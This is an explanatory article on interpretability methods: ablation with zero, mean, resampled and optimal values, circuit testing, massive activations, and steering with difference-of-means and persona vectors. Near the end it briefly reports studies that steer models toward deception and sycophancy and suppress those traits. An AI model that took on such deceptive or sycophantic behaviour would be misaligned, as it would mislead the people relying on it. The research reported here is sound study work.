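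| Method | Replacement | Change if output is max(0, a − 6) | Change if output is a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 8 | 50 |
| Mean | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| Resample | 0 or 10 | 8 | 50 |
| Optimal | 8 for the first network, 5 for the second | 4 | 25 |

In the first network, zero ablation makes the output 0 on every picture, which changes it by 4 for dogs and not at all for cats, so the mean squared change is (16 + 0)/2 = 8. Mean ablation has the same effect, because the mean, 5, which the unit never outputs, is below the threshold of 6. Resampling puts in the right value half of the time and otherwise moves the output up or down by 4, so the mean squared change is again 8. The best constant, 8, makes the output 2 on every picture. This is wrong by 2 each time, so the mean squared change is 4.

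### What mean ablation leaves in place

Mean ablation replaces a unit's activity on every input with its mean, which preserves the mean but removes the variation. The dog unit averages 5 over all the pictures both before and after mean ablation, but its activity no longer varies between 10 and 0. A change in the output therefore shows that the variation mattered, not that the mean is a cause. To test whether the mean is a cause, the experimenter would have to change the mean and keep the variation, for example by adding a constant to the unit's activity on every input.

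A null result is just as easy to misread. Suppose a unit's activity a is 5 on every input and the network's output is max(0, a − 3). Mean ablation changes nothing because it replaces 5 with 5, but zero ablation lowers the output from 2 to 0. The network depends on the unit's constant level, and mean ablation cannot detect this dependence.

Zero ablation removes both the level and the variation. When the output is a, the mean squared change under zero ablation is the variance of the activations plus the square of their mean, or 25 + 25 = 50. Mean ablation removes only the variance, so the change is 25. If a unit's effects are roughly linear, a researcher can run both methods to tell how much of the damage comes from losing the level. The comparison is less informative if the effect has a threshold. In the first network, both methods give 8 because levels of 0 and 5 are both too low to have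 an effect, although a higher level would have one.

### The output at the average activation

Mean ablation does not necessarily show how a network behaves when a unit is in its typical state, although it is sometimes taken to. In the dog network, the output at the mean activation is 0, while the average output is 2. The two differ because the output is not a straight-line function of the activation. When the function bends upwards, as max(0, a − 6) does, the output at the mean activation can't exceed the average output, a result known as Jensen's inequality. The inequality is reversed when the function levels off. For example, if the output is min(a, 4), it is still 4 for dogs and 0 for cats, with an average of 2, but it is 4 at the mean activation of 5.

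Mean ablation can even reverse the apparent sign of a unit's effect. The network with the threshold and the network that levels off have identical activations and outputs on every picture. Mean ablation lowers the average output from 2 to 0 in the network with the threshold, so the unit's signal appears to raise the output. It raises the average output from 2 to 4 in the network that levels off, so the same signal appears to lower the output.

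According to Li and Janson, the mean is the best constant when the output is linear in the unit's activation, the slope is unrelated to the activation, and the loss is the squared difference in output. If the slope is related to the activation, another constant can be better. Suppose a unit has activation 4 on one input, where its slope is 3, and activation 0 on another, where its slope is 1. Replacing both activations with their mean, 2, gives a mean squared change in output of 20. The best constant is the average of the activations weighted by squared slope, which is 3.6 and gives a mean squared change of 7.2.

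### Averaging activations or averaging effects

McGrath and colleagues draw attention to the order of operations in these methods. Mean ablation averages the activations first and then runs the network once on the result. Resample ablation runs the network with many different activations and then averages the effects:

average output on x = ∫ f(x, c) p(c) dc

where p(c) is the probability of drawing activation c. For a picture of a dog, whose normal output is 4, mean ablation gives 0. Resampling gives 4 on half of the runs and 0 on the rest, which averages 2. For a cat, mean ablation changes nothing, and resampling raises the average output from 0 to 2.

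McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled of the older methods, because every set of values it inserts has occurred naturally. They add that zero is usually an atypical value unless training included dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. Resampling also lets the experimenter choose which inputs to draw from, and so hold constant a property that might otherwise confound the result.

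Advocates of resampling also object that training doesn't teach a network to respond sensibly to a value that never occurs, so its response to the mean may be arbitrary. If the mean happens to raise the network's estimates, mean ablation will look harmful on inputs where the estimates were already too high and helpful where they were too low, even if the unit's normal activity is irrelevant on both kinds of input. Another objection is that a constant may trigger a backup elsewhere in the network that a misleading signal would not.

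The disadvantage of resampling is noise. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied a lot between replacements. In the dog network, each resampled run gives 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, so an average of 15 runs has a standard error of about 0.5.

Opposite changes can cancel in an average. Resampling lowers the dog network's output by 2 on dogs and raises it by 2 on cats, so the average change is zero. A researcher can detect these changes by squaring them before averaging or by reporting each class separately.

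### Spoofing

Li and Janson object that a replacement can do harm either by deleting information that the network needed or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed value may cause the network to treat one input as another. It may also conflict with the information from the other units, so that the network processes the input in a way that never occurred in training.

In one example, a network has two inputs and two labels, and its output depends entirely on one component. If the network merely lost that component's information, it could sensibly give each label a probability of 0.5, and the loss, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, would be log 2, or about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The component takes the inserted value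 naturally on the other input, so using natural values does not prevent spoofing, where the replacement misleads the network instead of only removing information.

The dog network allows an exact split. For any constant c, the mean squared change in its output is

Var(f(X)) + (f(c) − E[f(X)])²

The first term is 4. It is the error that remains with any constant, because the output can no longer vary with the picture. The second term is the additional error from a constant that gives the wrong average output. With zero or the mean, it is (0 − 2)² = 4, so half of the measured damage comes from the choice of replacement. With a constant of 8, it is zero.

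Li and Janson prove that no replacement unrelated to the input can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it could take, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. In the dog network, constants of 0 and 10 each give a loss of 8, so choosing randomly between them also gives a loss of 8, while a constant of 8 gives a loss of 4.

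They then measured the difference in GPT-2 on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". They removed each of 156 components in turn, either a whole attention head, which moves information between positions, or a whole block of hidden units. They compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names.

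| Method | Mean increase in loss | Increase under optimal ablation as a share of this, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson attribute about two-thirds of the effect of mean ablation on a typical component to spoofing. The correlations also show that the choice of value can change which components appear most important. The ranking from zero ablation agreed least with the counterfactual ranking, which is a reason for caution about the many studies of selectivity that relied on zero ablation.

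The choice of replacement value also affects how good an explanation of a network appears. Researchers had worked out by hand which connections GPT-2 uses for this task, and Li and Janson tested that explanation by ablating everything outside it. Under the other ablation methods, an automated search found smaller sets of connections with 84 to 85% less loss, which makes the manual explanation look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best set of the same size had only 29% less loss. Much of the manual explanation's apparent failure may therefore have come from the values used to replace the other components.

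In a second experiment, Li and Janson studied where GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disrupted the name of the subject, then restored groups of five attention layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. With random noise as the disruption, the best group restored 20.2%, and groups in an apparently unimportant range restored 7.0% on average. With an optimal constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, which distinguishes the layers that matter much more clearly.

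Optimal ablation has the lowest loss by definition, so a low loss isn't independent evidence that it is the right measure. Optimal ablation measures how well the network could do without a component's information. A researcher who wants to know what happens when a unit's signal is wrong would do better to resample. The best constant also depends on the task and the loss, and the experimenter has to find it by gradient descent. When an explanation leaves out many components, each with its own tuned constant, some of the network's performance could come from the tuning.

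### The most common value

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose replacing a unit's activation with its most common value. They suspect that a unit has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving the activation away from this default adds noise. To find the most common value, they sort the activations into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the bin that contains the most.

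The experiments compared three replacement values, the unit's most common value, its mean and zero, in the attention layers of three language models and an image model. The share of units replaced, chosen at random, increased in steps of 10%. With half of the units replaced, the accuracy of the language model Mistral 7B fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the most common value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. The differences are small because most of these units have activations spread evenly around zero, which makes the three values nearly equal. In the image model, the differences were not significant. With 90% of units replaced, the most common value did worse than both zero and the mean in one language model, RoBERTa.

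Resampling left Mistral with an accuracy of at most 27.0%. Pochinkov and colleagues took the resampled activations from random characters, random tokens and text generated by another model, which makes the comparison harsher than if they had used ordinary inputs.

An advantage of using the most common value is that the unit actually produces it. But for some units in their study, the distribution of activity had two peaks, so the method requires a choice between them. The dog unit is an extreme case, since 0 and 10 are equally common. Either choice gives a mean squared change of 8, twice that of the best constant.

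### Which inputs the mean comes from

The description "we replaced the unit with its mean" is incomplete because the mean depends on the reference inputs, the set over which the researcher averages. For the dog unit, the mean is ten times the proportion of dogs in that set.

| Reference inputs | Mean | Output after mean ablation | Change for dogs | Change for cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats only | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
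| Half dogs, half cats | 5 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 80% dogs | 8 | 2 | −2 | +2 |
| Dogs only | 10 | 4 | 0 | +4 |

If a researcher replaces the unit's activity with its mean over pictures of dogs and then tests the network on dogs, the unit appears to do nothing. If the researcher uses the mean over pictures of cats instead, the unit appears essential on the same test. Both results are correct, because differences in the unit's activity among pictures of dogs don't matter, but the difference between dogs and cats does. To support a claim that the unit helps the network tell dogs from cats, the researcher needs to average over pictures of both and report the proportions.

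In language models, the researcher also has to decide whether to average over positions. Li and Janson calculated a separate mean for each position from 20,000 samples, but their prompts varied in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation, and ablation would remove nothing. They avoided this by pooling the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

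The choice of reference inputs does not always make much difference. Li and Janson also took means over the sentences with changed names, and the average increase in loss was 0.0412, compared with 0.0405 with means over the original sentences. The two sets differ only in their names, which probably explains the similar results.

Replacing a unit's activity with its mean is riskier when the inputs used to compute the mean differ more from the test inputs. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts language models from a well-resourced language to others with little training data, replaces the outputs of attention heads with their means over the source language. It then evaluates the models on the target languages. If a head behaves differently in the two languages, the replacement both removes variation in its output and shifts that output towards its usual level for the source language,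 so the result may combine two effects.

A researcher can also replace each activation with the mean of its own class, which is 10 for a dog and 0 for a cat. This has no effect on the dog network, because the unit doesn't vary within either class. In general, a class mean is a good substitute for a unit's activations only in networks where variation within the class has no effect. The replacement still depends on the input, so Li and Janson would call this a partial ablation. They suggest a related test for whether a component merely sorts inputs into a few groups. The experimenter finds a small number of constants and uses, for each input, the one that gives the lowest loss. If the loss is close to normal, those few values can replace all the component's activity, as 0 and 10 can for the dog unit.

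### Values the network never produces

A replacement value can be normal for one unit and still be impossible in combination with the values of the others. Suppose a second unit is the reverse of the dog unit, at 0 for dogs and 10 for cats, and the output is max(0, a₁ − 6) + max(0, a₂ − 6). One of the two units is always at 10, so the output is 4 on every picture. Setting both units to their mean of 5 makes the output 0. The output never depended on which animal was in the picture, so none of this damage comes from lost information. The output falls because it relied on one of the two units being high, and mean ablation leaves neither high.

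Resampling avoids the problem only if the experimenter takes both activations from the same other picture, which leaves the output at 4. If the activations come from two separate pictures, both units are at 10 on a quarter of the runs, which gives an output of 8, and both are at 0 on another quarter, which gives an output of 0.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this kind of mismatch is hard to avoid. In their simplest case, the activations of two units for one class fill a circle of radius r. One input lies at the right-hand edge and another at the top. If an experimenter combines the first unit's activation from the right-hand input with the second unit's from the top input, the result is 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. With enough such combinations, some results will fall outside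 any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three popular intervention methods moved activity in trained networks away from its natural distribution, even when the network's behaviour changed as intended.

Unnatural values aren't always a problem. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in a direction that doesn't affect later computation. The dog unit never outputs 5, but changing its activation from 0 to 5 on a picture of a cat doesn't change the network's output, because both values are below the threshold. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, 2 − |a − 5|), where a is the dog unit's activation. It outputs 0 on every real picture, because a is always 0 or 10, but mean ablation sets a to 5 and makes it output 2. If that unit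 influences the answer, the experimenter will measure the effect of a mechanism that the network never uses on real pictures.

Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues point out that a change may alter an intermediate layer without affecting the final output. Such a change would be harmless for a claim about the output but could mislead a researcher studying that layer.

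Li and Janson doubt that experimenters should insist on combinations of activations that occur naturally. The other activations in a layer nearly determine any one of them, so almost any change to a single unit produces a combination that would never occur. Choosing only values that fit the other units would not help much, because it would nearly restore the original activation and so remove very little. In their view, the important question is how later layers respond to the value. Grant and colleagues' distinction between harmless and pernicious cases also suggests this.

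Telling the two apart in a real network is still difficult. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers have no ground truth for which of their successful interventions worked for the right reason. One precaution is to try several replacement values. For instance, if the dog network contained the extra unit, zero ablation and a constant of 8 would both leave it inactive, and their disagreement with mean ablation would be a reason to look for it.

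### Circuits under different ablation methods

The choice of value matters most when researchers replace the activity of a large part of a network at once. They do this to test a circuit, which is a set of components and connections thought to carry out a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the network can still do the task. Several papers from 2026 repeated such tests with a second ablation method and found mixed results.

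Some broad conclusions were the same under zero and mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found with both methods that circuits made of whole components were not specific to their tasks. Removing one task's circuit hurt performance on another task about as much as removing that other task's own circuit did.

The choice of value may also change which circuit a researcher finds, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but the connections found only with tokens of one frequency generally helped with the other frequencies too. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency gave different circuits that did the same job. So a researcher who gets different circuits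 from two ablation methods can't conclude from this alone that the network has two mechanisms for the task.

Some circuits stop working when the ablation method changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests its circuits by giving every excluded connection the activation from an altered prompt. When it switched to mean ablation, its circuits for a code-documentation task had an accuracy of 0 in two models, but one in a third model still scored 0.92. The circuits that still worked after a change of method generally kept most of the network's connections. This fits the idea that small errors from unsuitable values add up as an experimenter replaces more activity.

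A high score under zero ablation is also not enough to show that the network normally relies on the heads left active. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, scores varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In one model, when all other heads were set to zero, a comparison set of attention heads preserved accuracy better than the proposed circuit on several languages. Yet removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* suggests that zeroing the other heads may have helped by silencing some that normally interfere, or that the heads may be partly redundant.

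## Raising, lowering and fixing a unit's activity

Mean ablation fixes a unit at its mean, which keeps the level of its activity and removes the variation. A shift does the opposite, because it adds a constant to every activation. Comparing the two shows in which way a unit matters. If m is the unit's mean activity over a stated set of inputs, its activation on input x is

a(x) = m + (a(x) − m)

Here m is the unit's level, which is the same on every input, and a(x) − m is its variation.

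### Level and variation in a small network

Suppose a network should answer 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest. Unit A outputs 5 on every input. Unit B outputs +1 when the right answer is 1 and −1 when it is 0. The network answers 1 when A + B exceeds 5.

| Intervention | A + B when the right answer is 1 | A + B when the right answer is 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 100% |
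| Fix A at its mean, 5 | 6 | 4 | 100% |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Fix B at its mean, 0 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Add 2 to A, or to B | 8 | 6 | 50% |
| Subtract 2 from A, or from B | 4 | 2 | 50% |

Unit A has the same mean for both classes, so it would rank last by selectivity. The network still fails without it, because A's constant activity of 5 keeps the total close enough to the threshold for B to determine the answer. A's level therefore matters even though only B's variation carries information about the input. B's level also matters, but only through its sum with A's, so adding 2 to A and subtracting 2 from B leaves the totals at 6 and 4.

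The damage from a shift does not show that the mean over inputs is itself a cause, because accuracy depends on how much the experimenter adds on each run. Adding 2 to B on every input raises its mean to 2 and reduces accuracy to 50%. Adding 4 to B only when it is +1 also raises its mean to 2, but the totals are then 10 and 4, and the network is still always right.

An experimenter can also keep a unit's mean activity m fixed and rescale the variation around it, by replacing a(x) with m + k(a(x) − m). For unit B, any positive k leaves accuracy at 100%, and k = −1 reduces it to 0%. The network uses only the sign of B's deviation from m, so the size of the difference between B's class means doesn't affect accuracy.

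### Activations that hardly vary

Some large language models depend on activations much like unit A's. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest and barely change with the input. They occur in fixed units and at particular positions, such as the first word of a text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,556.8 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while typical activations were around 0.2.

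When Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero, at most four per text, the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. Since the large activations are nearly constant, setting them to zero is almost the same as shifting them by −m. The results therefore show that accuracy depends on the mean level of these activations but not measurably on their variation around it.

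*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table shows the perplexity of three of them on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Normal | Large activations set to zero | Large activations set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
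| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

The variation was unimportant in all three, but the importance of the level ranged from total to slight. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones in advance. Even a very large mean activity is therefore poor evidence that a network depends on it.

### Dose-response curves

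Testing a single replacement value can miss an effect that appears at another. A dose-response curve shows the network's average output for each of a series of values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the effect of setting a variable x to a value α as

E[y | do(x = α)] − baseline

where the baseline is the average of E[y | do(x = α)] over the values of α. They state this for input units, but the same calculation works for hidden ones. If an experimenter fixes unit B at −1, the network never answers 1, and if B is at +1 it always does. The baseline is 0.5, and the two effects are −0.5 and +0.5.

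The curve for unit A has three parts.

| Value of A | Share of inputs on which the network answers 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 0% | 50% |
| Above 4, up to 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Above 6 | 100% | 50% |

The curve is flat around A's normal value of 5, so the gradient there is zero. A ranking that multiplies activation by gradient would give A a score of 5 × 0 = 0, even though setting A to zero halves the network's accuracy.

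Fixing and shifting the same unit can give different dose-response curves. Fixing B gives an accuracy of 50% at every value, because it removes the variation in B's activity. Shifting B leaves accuracy at 100% for any shift above −1 and up to 1, and reduces it to 50% outside that range. A researcher who publishes such a curve therefore has to say which intervention produced it.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) measures how a model's output changes as one unit is fixed at increasing values. The unit is in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2, and was chosen because it has large outgoing weights that barely change the score of any particular next word. The paper repeats this with 20 random units from the last two layers. Higher values of the chosen unit made the model much less certain about the next word but hardly changed the rank of the correct one.

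The proposed explanation is a normalisation step that divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation. A large activation in this unit increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the scores of all the words together. For example, if two words have scores of 2 and 0, the model gives the first a probability of 88%. Halving both scores reduces that to 73%, but the first word is still the more likely one.

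The curve shows what the unit can do when an experimenter sets its activity, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text. The paper includes this warning and reports cases in which raising the unit's activity made the model more certain. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) notes that the effects of such units on ordinary text had not yet been examined, and measures how ablating them changes the model's uncertainty.

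### Choosing a natural range

The right range of values depends on the claim being tested. To learn what a unit's ordinary variation does, an experimenter should stay within the values the unit takes on a stated set of inputs, for instance between its 1st and 99th percentiles. For unit A, that range contains only the value 5, so staying within it changes nothing. To learn whether the level matters, the experimenter has to leave the range, and the result then describes how the network responds to activity it never normally produces. For example, setting LLaMA2-7B's largest activation to zero moves it about 18 standard deviations from its mean. The collapse that follows shows that the model relies on a constant, but it doesn't show how the model tells one text from another.

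Curves for different units are easier to compare when each value is given in standard deviations from the unit's mean. Shifts need a further check because they move each activation from its original value. If a unit's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 10, fixing the unit at 8 keeps it in range on every input, but a shift of 3 takes 30% of its activations above 10. The experimenter should report that share. The minimum and maximum are not enough to describe a unit with two peaks, because some values between them may never occur, as 0 never does for unit B.

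### The sentiment neuron

The best-known experiment in which researchers fixed a single unit is in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a recurrent network with one layer of 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte of text, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

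Radford and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the network's final activations to judge whether a review was positive or negative. One unit contributed far more than the others. Its activations on film reviews formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

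The evidence so far consisted of recordings. To test the unit's effect, Radford and colleagues held it at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. At +1, the network produced sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about wasted money and broken products. The unit did not vary within either condition, so the difference in tone must have come from the value they chose.

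Radford and colleagues print samples but do not count how often the tone matched or show what happens when other units are held at extreme values. The negative samples sometimes contained positive sentences, which they suggest may reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one. The experiment is still good evidence that setting this unit changes the sentiment of the text.

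Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how much classification depended on the unit. They removed it from the classifier's input, trained a new classifier on the remaining 4,095 activations, and tested the new classifier on four collections of reviews.

| Activations given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
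|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered performance by at most 0.66 percentage points, and slightly improved it on one collection, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on that collection, each using 100 random units, and most of them did better than the sentiment unit alone. Much of the information about sentiment was therefore available elsewhere in the network.

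The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from a classifier's inputs and left the language model intact. Their result shows that a classifier can work without the unit. Neither paper tested whether the language model would write equally well without it.

Even if a network can do without a unit's normal activity, setting the unit might still steer the text. Suppose two units, s₁ and s₂, each output +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and a network calls a review positive when 2s₁ + s₂ is above zero. Fixing s₁ at +1 makes the total 3 or 1, so the network calls every review positive, and fixing it at −1 makes the network call every review negative. But if s₁ is fixed at its mean of 0, the network relies on s₂ and is right every time. Setting s₁ is therefore enough to control the answer, even though the network doesn't need its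 normal activity to answer correctly. Unit A in the earlier network is the reverse case, because the network needs A's level but setting A to any value in its natural range doesn't change any answer.

Donnelly and Roegiest also compared a classifier that used final activations with one that used activations averaged over all the positions in a text. On the Stanford collection of short reviews, the final-activation classifier was more accurate, at 91.76% against 88.03%. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence, its accuracy fell to 52.17%, while the accuracy of the classifier that used averages rose to 89.13%.

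### Class means as settings

Later researchers took the values for such interventions from class means. *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021) finds units whose activity predicts that a concept is present in a text, then fixes them at the average values they have when it is present, so that the model writes about the concept. A different method shifts each unit by the difference between its two class means.

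In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) point out that fixing and shifting a unit's activity both replace an activation a with ωa + β. If m₀ is the unit's mean on ordinary text and m₁ is its mean on text with the concept, fixing uses ω = 0 and β = m₁, and shifting uses ω = 1 and β = m₁ − m₀. The researchers propose choosing ω as well as β, so that the spread of the new activations matches the spread on text with the concept.

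Suppose a unit outputs 0 or 4 equally often on ordinary text, and 5 or 7 equally often on text with the concept. Its mean outputs are 2 and 6.

| Method | Formula | New values |
|---|---|---|
| Fix at the class mean | 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Shift by the difference in means | a + 4 | 4 and 8 |
| Match the mean and the spread | 0.5a + 5 | 5 and 7 |

All three give the unit a mean of 6, but only the last gives it the values it takes on text with the concept. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the spread of activations differs between toxic and non-toxic sentences in one language model, Gemma2-2B, so a plain shift can overshoot. When reducing a concept such as toxicity, they also leave any activation outside the recorded range unchanged, because they have no data on where to move it.

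### Difference-of-means directions

A shift can also move every unit in a layer at once. The researcher averages the layer's activations over the inputs of each class, which gives two lists of class means, μ₁ and μ₀, and subtracts one from the other:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

Each entry in d is one unit's difference in class means. While the network runs, the researcher adds a multiple of d to the layer's activations h:

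h′ = h + αd

This is called steering, and d is a difference-of-means direction. A unit whose means differ by 3 moves by 3α, and a unit with equal means stays where it is. The amount of activity along the direction on a given run is

s = (h · d)/|d|

where h · d multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |d| is the length of d. With two units and d = (3, 4), the length is 5. If the activations are (2, 1), s is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. Adding d once changes the activations to (5, 5) and raises s to 7.

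Steering uses the averages only to estimate d before the run begins, and entering the same numbers without averaging anything would produce the same output. During the run, later layers receive h + αd, so the cause on each run is the activation along d, which depends on where that particular input started. Suppose a model's reply is cheerful whenever this activation, s, exceeds 5, and the researcher raises s by 5. A prompt that starts at 2 moves to 7 and gets a cheerful reply. A prompt that starts at −3 reaches only 2 and doesn't get one, and a prompt that starts at 6 would have got a cheerful reply anyway.

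### Directions for true and false statements

Researchers can also find a direction by training a probe to classify activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the causal effects of directions from trained probes and from differences of means in the language models LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. They used each method to compute a direction from the models' activations on simple true and false statements, such as claims that a city is in a certain country.

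They then gave the models statements about the meanings of Spanish words and asked whether each was true. While the model processed a false statement, they added the direction to its activations at a few positions, and they subtracted it for true statements. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own measure, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For false statements, they calculated the effect as

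(P* − P₀)/(P₁ − P₀)

P₀ is the model's average preference for "true" over "false" on false statements without intervention, P₁ is the same average on true statements, and P* is the average on false statements with the direction added. If P₀ is −0.6, P₁ is 0.6 and the intervention raises the preference on false statements to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the intervention raises the preference on false statements to the level for true ones.

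The table gives the effects in the 13B model. In each cell, the first number is for making false statements seem true and the second for making true ones seem false.

| Text used to find the direction | Trained probe (logistic regression) | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 |
| The same, with negated versions | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 |
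| The same, with "x is smaller than y" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 |

Among directions found from true and false statements, the difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across the two models. Its lead was much smaller in the 70B model, where the trained probe had the largest effect in the other two comparisons. All the methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so classification accuracy was a poor guide to causal effect.

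Marks and Tegmark explain the gap by noting that when another property also varies, a probe can learn a direction that is better for reading truth but changes that property when added to the activations. Suppose truth t is +1 or −1, another property f varies independently of it, and two units have activations h₁ = t + f and h₂ = f. Between true and false statements, the mean of h₁ differs by 2 and the mean of h₂ stays the same, so d is (2, 0). A probe can do better by subtracting h₂ from h₁, which gives t exactly, so it learns the direction (1, −1). A false statement with f = 3 has activations (2, 3). Adding (2, 0) gives (4, 3), which changes t to +1 and leaves f at 3. Adding (1, −1) gives (3, 2), which also changes t to +1 but lowers f to 2.

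This advantage depends on balanced data. If f were on average 1 higher for true statements, the difference of means would be (3, 1), and adding it would change f too. The difference of means includes every feature whose average differs between the classes, whether or not the researcher intended it to.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the information claim, because it shows that a direction can change a model's judgements of truth without representing truth. The direction in that row came from text with likely or unlikely final words and had nothing to do with truth, but it still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because true statements in the Spanish test were also much more probable, with a correlation of 0.95.

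### Persona vectors and their side effects

Recent work applies the same method to a model's character. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference in mean activations between responses that show a trait and responses that do not. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses such vectors to measure s from activations averaged over the words of a response and, separately, to intervene by adding the vector while the model decides, for example, how much money to share.

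Raising the coefficient α does not always strengthen a trait. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that trait scores rise steadily with α, except for traits such as dependability, which have little room to rise because the model already shows them. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried coefficients from 1 to 20 on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the trait became stronger at first and then weaker, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. The two results are compatible if *PERSONA* tested only coefficients low enough that the traits were still getting stronger.

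Bas and Novak also compared steering with telling the same model to adopt the behaviour. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

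Steering did slightly better than instructions for general tendencies and much worse for roles that require knowledge. It also had large side effects, with relevance averaging 44.0, compared with about 80 for instructions, and coherence averaging 49.3, compared with about 88.

Across the 50 behaviours, a larger difference between the two classes did not predict better steering (correlation −0.045). Bas and Novak describe this difference as one between activations in some places and between trait scores in others, which makes the result weaker evidence about mean activity. They also found that vectors computed from more examples worked better, although the raw differences were smaller. Sampling error would produce this pattern, since chance inflates the differences between small samples.

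Because the curve bends, a comparison at one coefficient can mislead. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) added the same vectors to models in ordinary chats and in tool-use tasks. In all five cases that met the paper's criteria, the effect was larger with tools at some coefficients and smaller at others. Pinto recommends measuring the whole curve in both settings. The paper also used random vectors of the same length as a control. Without that control, a researcher can't tell whether an effect depends on the vector's direction or would follow from any disturbance of that size.

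Suppressing a trait can have side effects too. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), subtracting persona vectors reduced unwanted traits to below 6% of responses and usually left more than 89% of responses coherent, but with a Llama model's hallucination vector, coherence fell to 40% at the strongest setting. The vectors also seemed to overlap with the models' tendency to refuse requests. This mostly made the models safer, except with a Llama model's sycophancy vector. Each figure comes from a single run.

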